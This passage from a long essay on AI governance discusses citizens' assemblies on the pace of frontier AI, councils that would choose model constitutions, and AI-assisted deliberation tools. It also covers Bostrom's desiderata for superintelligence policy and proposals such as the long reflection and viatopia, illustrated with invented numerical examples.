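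Comparing participants' answers before and after an event can't separate the effect of discussion from that of everything else, such as reading at home. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, came closer to isolating it at a poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns first and expanding an airport second, and the other half did the reverse. Discussion had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which had attracted little attention, than on views about the airport, which was already a prominent dispute. Few people have ranked long-run AI trajectories, so discussion might do a lot to order their preferences, but probably less once parties and campaigners have taken sides.

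Discussion could also create a cycle. If the Excluded had started with Treaty in second place and then learned how long it would delay useful products, they might have ranked Race above Treaty. Removing the cycle also doesn't settle how much each group should count. With equal weights, Treaty would now win on points as well, because Race's total falls from 170 to below 145. But Joint project would still win if the Excluded counted four times.

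### A world assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call for an assembly to address the conflict over the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both national governments and the leading laboratories.

Their argument starts from the race among American laboratories, which is part of a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American laboratories and officials use against binding rules, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

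Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Many people describe them as the latter, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag, enough to feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare. In these races, the stag corresponds to a safe pace of development and the hare to a temporary lead.

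Some invented numbers show what trust does in this game. They give the value to one power of each combination of choices:

| | Other power slows down | Other power races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the other power will slow down, slowing down is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

that is, when p is above two-thirds. Two powers that both want a slowdown may therefore race because neither trusts the other enough. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, no probability would be high enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

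Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals in a stag hunt need assurance more than coercion. They need to verify what others are doing, and they need a witness every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inspect their systems. But evaluators who work by arrangement with a laboratory, and judge it against its own risk thresholds, can't reassure its competitors, let alone a foreign government. A world assembly would be a more credible witness because it would have no stake in which side leads.

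Lay members could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would still depend on technical evaluators. The US and Chinese governments would also have to trust the lottery and the briefing. Members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to contradict their governments, which would make their testimony less useful.

The first official reactions to the September calls for a slowdown don't fit the stag hunt well. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion article from the European citizens' group Eumans, says that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that the White House adviser David Sacks told laboratories they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for continued restrictions on China's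 access to advanced chips. A government that thinks the danger is small has little reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a lead, even if a trustworthy witness could report on its rival's behaviour. Public statements may be bargaining positions, though, so they are weak evidence of what either government would accept.

Landemore has proposed related bodies before. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that an assembly with members from all over the world should replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board (Democracy Without Borders). In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang also argued for selection by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*.

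*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. Landemore proposes a process in three tiers because she doubts there is time to start with a full world assembly. First, within months, AI systems would ask very many people what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and would draft an interim statement from the answers. People would then discuss and revise the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a world assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but their critics can still cite. She also suggests excluding those who refuse to take part from joint safety research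 and favourable chip-supply arrangements.

### A place in the United Nations talks

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, already brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), every government, including those of developing countries, has an equal seat. That gives the Excluded more standing than they have in talks between the leading powers, but only through their governments.

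Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other types ranked safety first. The contributors chose to write, so they don't represent the public, but their different priorities are a reason not to let governments speak for everyone.

A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens to deliberate as part of these talks. It would combine global citizen deliberation with community assemblies organised by local groups. Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meeting, published recommendations on 31 July for the next Dialogue, and scheduled workshops in September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data, a campaign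 group that acts as interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track, had already set out a similar combination. The group's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists, among five options, an independent world assembly with a core of members chosen by lot and self-organised local assemblies around it.

The campaign's goal is more modest than Landemore and Tang's. A citizens' track could present recommendations to every government, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make a laboratory slow down.

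### A council to choose model constitutions

Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) offers a smaller proposal with a clearer source of power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose constitutions for AI models. A model's constitution sets out the values and rules that a laboratory trains it to follow. Laboratories currently write these documents with no formal democratic oversight.

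Council members would receive a three-month briefing on AI, then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions from candidates proposed by laboratories, research organisations, or members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test how models trained under each constitution behaved. It could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

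A laboratory could ignore the council, but the federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three constitutions. Frazier expects few laboratories to give up federal contracts, and thinks large companies and other buyers would come to prefer the same standard. The scheme would have less influence over a firm that earned far more from other customers than from the government, or whose product the government badly needed.

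Choosing three constitutions leaves room for different values, but the voting rule determines how much. If each member voted for three and the most popular won, a united group of 51 could choose all of them. A rule that let any third of the members choose one constitution would protect minorities better. The council could decide how models should behave but not whether to pursue Race or Treaty, and nobody outside the United States would have a seat.

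### What people have tried so far

Rose lists several recent American exercises, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. His article gives neither their recommendations nor any official response, so it shows that local deliberation on AI is happening but not that it has changed policy. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression dealt with the wider digital world. They recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson's office and openness about algorithmic decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

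Companies have run larger exercises on narrower questions. Landemore describes a 2022 forum in which Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later Meta forums, each with more than 1,000 participants, covered generative AI, including how open a chatbot should be with its users. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, says it has grown to include several companies.

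Anthropic went furthest in using public input. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans, and then trained a model on those principles. In some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. The experiment showed that public drafting was technically possible, but Anthropic chose not to rely on it for the new constitution it published in January 2026. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote that constitution with some outside experts and input from the model.

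OpenAI paid ten teams, selected from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company could have done. Anthropic's later interviews with nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries reached many more people, but an AI system conducted them and the participants did not discuss anything with each other. The interviews also left out people who don't use the product, including many of the Excluded.

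### Machines as mediators

Human facilitators can manage only a few people at a time, and some researchers have tried to automate part of their work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used these rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. Members wrote criticisms of the statement, and the system used them to revise it.

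The experiments involved 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were often less divided afterwards. The most successful statements followed the majority while including points from those who disagreed. The researchers obtained similar results with a sample that matched the British population.

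A margin of 56 to 44 is small, so the main advantage of using a machine is that it can serve many groups at once. The system worked from opinions the participants already had, without the expert briefing that a citizens' assembly provides, so a shared mistake could end up in the agreed text. A statement that everyone accepts may also be vague. The Hurried, the Cautious and the Excluded could all endorse "AI should be safe and benefit everyone" and still disagree as much as before about Race and Treaty.

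Generative social choice produces several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that if n people share k statements, any group of n/k people with similar views deserves one of them. Each person is matched with one statement, and each statement covers an equal share of the people. A set of statements fails the paper's test if at least n/k people would all rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level but each rate their own below it.

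With 90 people and three statements, the procedure first asks a language model for the statement that would best satisfy a group of 30. It sets those 30 people aside, does the same with the remaining 60, and then writes a statement for the last 30. The researchers proved that the procedure passes the test if the model finds the best statements and predicts people's ratings accurately. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, more than four-fifths of 100 Americans said that a set of five statements represented them well. In the invented example, a set of three statements could include one for each group, which would give the people who have to resolve the conflict a clear record of it.

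Real language models make mistakes, so Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the theory in 2025 to searches that are only approximately right, and tested it on drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI-assisted synthesis to let assemblies involve tens of thousands of people while keeping discussion in small groups. Michiel Bakker, who helped create the Habermas Machine, has suggested using the best models to draft a global constitution for AI, an idea that Landemore included in her first tier.

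Landemore herself doubts that AI models are neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers people in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. If one of these models summarised the views of the Excluded, it might make them sound more like those of the Hurried. Landemore suggests having several models argue with one another, to put their disagreements on record, and reporting results by region. Because a few companies would still control all the models, she also wants people to revise the drafts.

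Replacing the participants with simulations would be a more radical step. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that substitute an algorithm's version of citizens' views for real participation. A simulation can reproduce what similar people have said before, but it can only predict whether a real participant would have changed her mind after meeting the others.

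### Objections and replies

Whoever organises an assembly can influence its result by choosing the question, the witnesses and the options. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and industry has a direct interest in which constitutions win. An organiser could also produce single-peaked preferences by describing the choice as a matter of speed and leaving out who will be in control. Rival camps can reduce this danger by choosing witnesses together, and members can call their own witnesses. Holding two assemblies with separate organisers and comparing their conclusions would be a stronger check, but would cost roughly twice as much.

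Many assemblies have little power. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that campaign groups and academics have gained more access to successive AI summits but still have little influence over decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* criticises experiments in citizen deliberation on AI for lacking a realistic strategy for gaining power. Frazier would give assemblies power through government purchasing, and Ireland did so through a referendum. DemocracyNext wants the European Union to give a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI legal force. But more power would make an assembly a more attractive target, including for anyone who could use persuasive AI systems on its members.

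Slowness is a serious problem when an assembly has to decide about a particular model, because a laboratory may be ready to release the model before the assembly has finished its briefing. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies should instead work out what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing it, which does not usually require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. An assembly could set a maximum acceptable risk a year before anyone needed to apply it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel panels on safety, economic change, rights and the global commons, with a joint panel to resolve conflicts between them, and claims that such panels could reconvene quickly. But technical experts would still have to estimate the risk of each system, and their estimates might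 differ by more than the limit itself.

A random sample's accuracy depends mainly on its own size, so an assembly of a few hundred people can usually reflect a clear majority preference among eight billion. If 60 percent of a population prefer Treaty to Race, fewer than two in every hundred random samples of 100 people will contain a majority for Race, whether the population is eight million or eight billion. Small groups can easily be missed. Azerbaijan has about 10 million people, so a world assembly of 100 would have only about a 12 percent chance of including anyone from there, and an assembly of 800 about a 63 percent chance. These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. Community assemblies could include people the lottery misses, but their organisers and participants are self-selected.

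The other eight billion people will not have heard the evidence or taken part in the discussion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. At a deliberative poll in Canberra in October 1999, nearly three-quarters of participants supported a proposal to become a republic by the end, but it won only 45 percent of the vote in Australia's national referendum two weeks later. An assembly that chose Treaty might also leave most voters unconvinced, and a treaty that has to last for decades needs their support.

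Sceptics also doubt that lay people can judge machines that do not yet exist. In response, Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) cites a precedent from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city created a review board of residents to consider whether Harvard should build a laboratory for research combining the DNA of different species, which was in dispute. The members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the work under safeguards close to those scientists had already recommended. The city appointed the members instead of drawing lots, but they showed that non-specialists can reach a sensible decision about an unfamiliar danger. Their task was easier than an AI assembly's would be, because they were deciding about one kind of laboratory in one city, and the city could change its rules later.

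An early assembly might also focus on the wrong problems. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, predicts that AI safety will not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. It imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as important and climate change as a problem for the distant future. Later governments might have cited its conclusion to justify inaction. A first assembly on AI could do similar harm if no others followed. Frazier's two-year terms, and his provision for recalling the council when capabilities change, would make that less likely.

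## Ruling out options and finding shared directions

After deliberating, a society can drop any option that another one dominates. In the invented example, that option is Patchwork slowdown. Nobody has to decide whose interests matter more to drop it, because no group is worse off under the option that dominates it.

Dominance seldom rules out much more than this. No option can dominate one that some group likes best, so Race, Treaty and Joint project all stay on the list. The test also tends to rule out fewer options as the number of groups grows. Suppose each group is equally likely to prefer either of two options, whatever the others prefer. Three groups will then all prefer the same option one time in four, but ten groups will do so only about one time in 500. Real groups agree more often than that, but a single dissenting group is enough to keep a bad option on the list.

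### Directions instead of destinations

In their work on superintelligence policy, Bostrom and colleagues look for a different kind of agreement. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change a person's policy views, wherever that person starts, without arguing for or assuming one set of values. They call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, like a weather map showing the wind at each place. Here the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows which way the circumstances should move someone who holds that position.

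In their notation, X is the emphasis a person thinks states should now give to some objective, such as economic equality, and Y is the special circumstances. The function f turns X into f(X), the emphasis the same person should favour once Y holds. In the simplest case, f adds the same amount to every X. It could also change what people mean by equality, because some kinds of inequality may stop mattering while others become more important.

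In a hypothetical example, three people rate the importance of economic equality at 8, 4 and 1 out of 10, and then learn that machines will replace most human labour.

- The first thinks inequality is unjust in itself. More income will now go to the owners of capital, so there is more injustice to correct, and she moves from 8 to 9.
- The second likes redistribution but worries that high taxes discourage work. This matters much less when people's work adds little to output, and he moves from 4 to 7.
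- The third wants the state only to prevent extreme poverty. Poverty could spread if wages collapsed, so she moves from 1 to 3.

They still disagree about how much equality matters, but all three now want more redistribution than before. A fourth person, who believes that people are entitled to keep whatever they acquire through fair exchange, might not change their view at all. The approach can still work with some exceptions like this. But Bostrom and colleagues concede that if every ideology responded in its own way, f would be no more than a "lookup table", and analysts would have to work through each ideology separately.

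A change also doesn't count as a shared direction if it would suit each party separately but nobody would want it as a general policy. For example, if advanced AI gave two countries stronger reasons to harm each other, attacking more would suit each of them, but nobody would recommend that everyone attack more.

### What to ask of an outcome

The result is a list of desirable qualities (desiderata), some for the outcome and some for the decision process. Five of the outcome desiderata matter most when people's interests conflict.

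Universal benefit means that everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, receives a share of the gains. Like the girl in Azerbaijan, they have a claim to a share because other people are exposing them to a risk. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, before anyone knows whether harm will occur. Compensation after the harm would fail if the victims were dead or the people responsible could not pay.

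Nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction, so compensation for that risk has to come in the futures that go well. Suppose a launch has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If L is what a person would lose by dying and G is what she gains from a successful launch, she breaks even on average when 0.9 × G = 0.1 × L, so G must be at least a ninth of L. At a risk of 50 percent, G must be at least as large as L. Bostrom and colleagues ask only for a reasonable degree of compensation and don't set a rate. They also warn that making innovators compensate others for every risk they create, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments.

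Some values are resource-satiable, which means that people can satisfy them almost completely with a limited amount of resources. Under epsilon-magnanimity, if people have little objection to such a value apart from the resources it uses, a very rich society should set aside the small share of resources needed to satisfy it. The name comes from epsilon, the letter that mathematicians use for a very small positive number.

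The main example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for every human being, paid for with 5 percent of world output. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost

7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year,

which is almost four times the whole world's output in 2017. For it to cost only 5 percent, the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger, depending on how one compares prices between countries. That takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace the growth would take about two centuries. Robin Hanson has argued that after the arrival of human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

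Today a generous basic income would take a large share of output and could persuade many people to stop working. Both objections weaken in an economy that machines have made enormously rich. Whether the powerful are generous at all then matters more than how generous they are. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and a little about animals. In a simple version, she bans factory farming once the cost of the ban, as a share of total income, falls below the weight she gives to animals. If that weight is 10 percent, income must exceed ten times the cost, and if it is 0.1 percent, income must exceed a thousand times the cost, which a rich enough society will reach. If she gives animals no weight, she never bans factory farming, however rich the society becomes.

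Abundance cannot settle a direct conflict of values. If one group wants to create large numbers of digital minds and another thinks it wrong to create any, no budget can satisfy both. The basic income calculation is also based on a fixed number of recipients. If digital minds qualified for the income and could copy themselves, the number of recipients might grow as fast as the economy. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also want a policy on creating new beings, to keep population growth from pushing average incomes down to subsistence.

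Continuity means keeping enough order for people to make and honour agreements, and avoiding needlessly large shifts in who holds wealth and power. It can favour people who are already well off. The paper describes a reshuffle in which everyone draws a name from an urn and takes over that person's position. Apart from the disruption, the poor would gain on average and the rich would lose. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to reduce inequality, not to have a few poor people change places with the rich. But someone in a poor country who expects the present ranking to last still has little reason to value continuity. The paper is meant to be "somewhat neutral" between the values and interests of influential actors, and few of the Excluded are influential.

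The goal of AI safety has a technical part and a social part. Researchers need techniques that make a superintelligent system behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance. Developers also need conditions that encourage them to use those techniques, since a firm racing its competitors may skip a precaution it knows about.

Conditional stabilisation is the desideratum that, if only drastic measures could prevent a catastrophe, somebody should be able to take them in time. The danger could arise even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted, because superintelligence might help someone invent a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. The measures might include intensive global surveillance, suppression of dangerous knowledge, or what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A person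 can support having these options ready while opposing their use unless nothing else could prevent a catastrophe.

### Insurance before the winner is known

Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, so until it arrives, people are partly behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Bostrom and colleagues therefore say that an early agreement to share the gains is like insurance.

The argument depends on risk aversion. Suppose that two powers have an equal chance of building superintelligence first. The winner will have 100 units of wealth and the loser 4, and the benefit of wealth is its square root, so that each extra unit is worth less to the rich than to the poor. Without an agreement, each power's expected benefit is

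½√100 + ½√4 = 6.

If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20 units, it is

½√80 + ½√24 ≈ 6.9.

Both should sign, even though the agreement creates no new wealth. Bostrom and colleagues extend the reasoning to power. They think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. A sharing agreement should therefore also protect some rights or a minimum of power for each individual.

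With the same numbers, the argument fails as the outcome becomes clearer. A power that believes its chance of winning is above about 73 percent does better without this agreement. Above about 83 percent, it would reject even the smallest transfer. An actor for whom every extra unit of wealth is worth as much as the last has nothing to gain from the agreement even at equal odds. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related worry about actors whose goals have no limit or who mainly want status. Abundance does not ease competition for status, since one person can rise only if another falls. The survey also describes a possible "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives.

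Insurance also does little for people who already know they will not win. The Excluded have no frontier laboratory, so they have no possible winnings to promise in return for payments under a sharing agreement. Two leading powers could insure each other and leave the Excluded out. Their claim to a share has to rest on the risk that others impose on them, or on the small cost of including them.

The best way to address the first problem is to make the commitment early, in a form that does not depend on the winner's later goodwill. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) with shareholders from many countries, stronger corporate governance and less risk that a government will expropriate the owners. Someone who owns shares in several competing companies gains if any of them wins. This would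 help only people who can buy the shares, so poor countries would need funding or free shares. A government that controlled the winning company might still seize it if the stakes became high enough.

### Agreement about disasters

People may agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to aim for. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that mass suffering, extinction and permanent disempowerment are bad under nearly all value systems, while people disagree widely about what a flourishing future would contain.

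Soon after the Second World War, the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence* that people can agree fairly easily on the most intolerable evils of their society, but much less easily on what an ideal society would be. He reasoned that evils such as poverty, war and disease are "with us here and now", so people who do not suffer from them can hear about them from those who do, compare claims and consider remedies. People know ideal societies only from dreams, so they have no shared experience to help them settle disputes about them.

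Popper also thought that aiming at an ideal society leads to violence. Building one takes a long time, and its planners have to keep the same aim throughout. So they must win over or crush anyone with a rival ideal, and suppress criticism in case their own supporters change their minds. A group that used AI to pursue its preferred final state for the world would have the same motive and better surveillance.

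The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this argument with Popper's negative utilitarianism, the view that politics should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. Popper held that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. A society can set minimum conditions without accepting this, as long as people agree more readily about disasters than about other outcomes. People who care about happiness as much as suffering can then rank the remaining options by happiness.

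Popper's explanation of why people agree fits AI less well. Nobody has lived through human extinction or under a government that superintelligence made permanent, so these dangers are forecasts, and people dispute forecasts. Disease, however, is on his list of evils, and he insisted that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones. The Hurried could cite him in favour of Race, since people are dying now of illnesses that advanced AI might cure. The Cautious could reply that extinction would be a disaster for the living as well. Both sides want to avoid early death, so their agreement about evils does not settle how fast to go.

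People do not fully agree even on which outcomes are disasters. A few writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, welcome a future in which humanity hands the world over to flourishing AI successors, though most people would consider that a catastrophe. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* leaves such proposals out of its main survey because whether they count as positive visions is one of the most contested questions in the field.

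Avoiding disaster is a weak guide to what should happen next, since a society could escape every obvious catastrophe and still fall far short of the best available future. It is more useful as the first of two stages. People first agree on minimum conditions and remove or change the options that fail them. They then rank the remaining options, and because all of these are acceptable, a mistaken choice should do less harm.

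### When the directions conflict

Bostrom and colleagues' list asks for both speed and safety, which conflict. In his later paper on timing, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

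Pausing once the system is built would spare the Hurried a long delay during development and let safety researchers test the finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. But that is also when a rival has most to gain by refusing to stop, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Stabilisation conflicts with spreading power. A surveillance system that can find a hidden weapons workshop can also find political opponents, and whoever controls it may use the threat of catastrophe to justify keeping it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that people's views on this often depend on which danger they fear most. Those who fear catastrophic misuse of AI tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who fear lock-in or dictatorship prefer to spread power, even if that means tolerating some disorder. The two groups may agree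 that both outcomes would be terrible and still want opposite policies.

To meet both concerns, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project that has a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice, and also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The main model is Intelsat, the international organisation founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A monopoly would end the race between developers, but everyone would depend on the project's internal controls. If those failed, there would be no independent competitor to limit the damage.

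The list gives no weights for settling such conflicts. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim it is complete, and they leave designing concrete policies to later work. Such policies would have to fit each actor's abilities and political constraints, and also preferences that the general analysis leaves out.

People who agree on which desiderata matter, but not on how much weight each deserves, can still compare two versions of the same option. If an amendment to Treaty guarantees poor countries a share without making anyone less safe or concentrating power, the amended version is better on one desideratum and no worse on the others. This is the dominance test again, applied to desiderata instead of groups. It can identify an improvement to Treaty even when it can't rank Treaty against Joint project.

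Some measures also help with many different goals. Better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that others keep their promises would be useful in nearly every future that *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* covers. Communities with different values need these tools to live side by side, and a society that wants to postpone its final choices needs them so that it can learn more first. But a small coalition could use the same tools to coordinate against everyone else, so broad access matters too.

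### Minimum conditions in the example

The simplest minimum condition is a score below which no group may fall. With Patchwork slowdown already gone, the result depends on where the society sets that floor:

| Lowest score any group may receive | Options that remain |
|---|---|
| 10 or less | Race, Treaty, Joint project |
| 11 to 35 | Treaty, Joint project |
| 36 to 40 | Joint project |
| 41 or more | None |

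A floor of 30 removes Race, which the Cautious score at 10. This also ends the majority cycle, and Treaty beats Joint project by two groups to one. A floor of 35 gives the same result, but a floor of 36 also removes Treaty, so Joint project wins without a vote. Someone who knows the scores and sets the floor can therefore choose the winner. Groups also have a reason to exaggerate. The Hurried could remove Joint project, even with a low floor, by reporting a score of 5 for it.

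It is harder to manipulate conditions that describe the trajectories themselves. Suppose that the society adopts three:

1. Developers must use the best available safety techniques.
2. Some accountable body must be able to stop a catastrophic deployment in time.
3. Everyone exposed to the risk must receive a share of the gains.

Joint project could meet all three if its members give it the necessary powers and controls. Treaty could meet the first two, but it doesn't guarantee the Excluded a share. The leading powers could correct this by adding a fund for poorer countries. If the fund took two points from the Hurried and one from the Cautious, and raised the Excluded from 35 to 45, the amended Treaty would score 58, 69 and 45. It would pass any floor that Joint project passes, although the Excluded would still prefer Joint project.

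Race is harder to repair. Its firms could promise everyone a share, but if they also had to stop whenever a system failed a safety test, they could no longer develop AI as fast as they can. The Hurried may object that the first two conditions were written to address the fears of the Cautious. A fourth condition could protect the Hurried by requiring any pause to have a review date and a stated test for ending it. Without this condition, a treaty could delay superintelligence indefinitely and still satisfy the other three, because there would be no gains to share.

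## Postponing choices that cannot be undone

An option that meets every minimum condition may still commit society to something permanent that one group hates. If people cannot agree on such a commitment, they may be able to postpone it. They would decide only what cannot wait, such as how to avoid a catastrophe, and leave the final shape of civilisation to people who will know more.

A small calculation shows when this pays. Suppose a society must adopt one of two permanent constitutions. One is worth 100 points and the other 40, and nobody yet knows which is which, so choosing now is worth 70 on average. Waiting costs 10 points, after which the society picks the better constitution with probability q. Waiting is the better policy when

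100q + 40(1 − q) − 10 > 70,

that is, when q is above two-thirds. It becomes less attractive if delay costs more or if reflection is unreliable. And if the society could switch constitutions later, it could adopt one at once and correct a mistake when it noticed one.

The calculation also assumes that the better constitution is better for everyone. When groups want different things, waiting settles their conflict only if reflection brings their views closer together or they use the time to find a compromise.

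### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reach existential security, then reflect, and only then pursue its potential. *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his description of the first phase as a place where existential risk, the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, "is low and stays low". Ord calls the second phase the Long Reflection. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which he imagines people taking their time to consider what they truly want and which future would be best. MacAskill has promoted the same idea. In some discussions, the reflection lasts tens of thousands of years, and decisions such as whether to settle other stars are left until the end.

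Decision-makers who followed this plan would concentrate on reducing risk and would refuse irreversible steps in the meantime. The risk would have to become very low. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe were one in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in 1,000 years would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

At one in 100,000 each year, it would be about 1 percent.

The proposal leaves open who takes part, how they will know they have finished, and who stops anyone from acting early. A company that sent ships to other stars during the discussion would settle part of the question by itself. An authority strong enough to prevent this would hold that power throughout the discussion and might not want to give it up.

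Reaching existential security may require superintelligence, but someone has to set a superintelligent system's goals before the reflection that was supposed to determine them has taken place. Builders could limit the first such systems to narrow tasks, such as preventing catastrophes, and postpone the rest. They would still have to decide what counts as a catastrophe, which people already dispute.

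### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general goal in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*. He calls it viatopia, a society that is well placed to find and reach a good final goal but does not yet know what that goal is. A long reflection would be one form of viatopia. He no longer assumes the waiting period must be long, because superintelligent systems might do a lot of thinking in a short time.

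MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to utopianism and protopianism. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but every generation has been confident about its ideal, and later generations have usually found it repellent. Protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term, tackles the most urgent problems one at a time, as Popper's piecemeal engineering did earlier. MacAskill likes much of this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. He compares viatopia to high ground for lost travellers, who can see that they should climb before they know where they are going.

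Some of its features would help a society whatever it wanted. MacAskill bases these on Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. For a whole society, he suggests:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
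- very low levels of catastrophic risk

Others would help it choose well. It would keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures would help people get as much as possible of what they value, and it would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

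Decision-makers would judge each policy by whether it moved society towards these conditions. However, MacAskill does not weight the conditions, and they can conflict. He asks whether society should accelerate AI to cure disease and create abundance, or slow down to gain wisdom and security. His list contains reasons for both, and he says that protopianism alone is not enough to decide.

He also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 percent chance of reaching 90 and a 40 percent chance of ending at zero would qualify, because its expected value is 54. But the definition depends on a scale of value, and the groups in the invented example have different scales, so the Cautious could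 consider a society a viatopia while the Hurried consider it a slow disaster.

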